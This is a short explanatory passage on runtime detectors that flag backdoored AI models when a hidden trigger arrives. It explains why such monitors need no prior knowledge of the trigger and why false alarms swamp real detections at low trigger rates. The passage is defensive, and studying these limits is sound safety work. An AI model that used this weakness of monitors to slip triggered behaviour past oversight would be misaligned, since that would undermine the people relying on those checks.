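Unlike a test before release, both kinds of detector can flag a backdoor when its trigger arrives, because they examine the model's response to that particular input. No one has to find the trigger beforehand, which would mean a hopeless search for a secret key. But the detector has to stop the response in time, without stopping too many others. If one input in a million contains a trigger and the detector wrongly flags 1% of normal inputs, it will raise about 10,000 false alarms for every real one.
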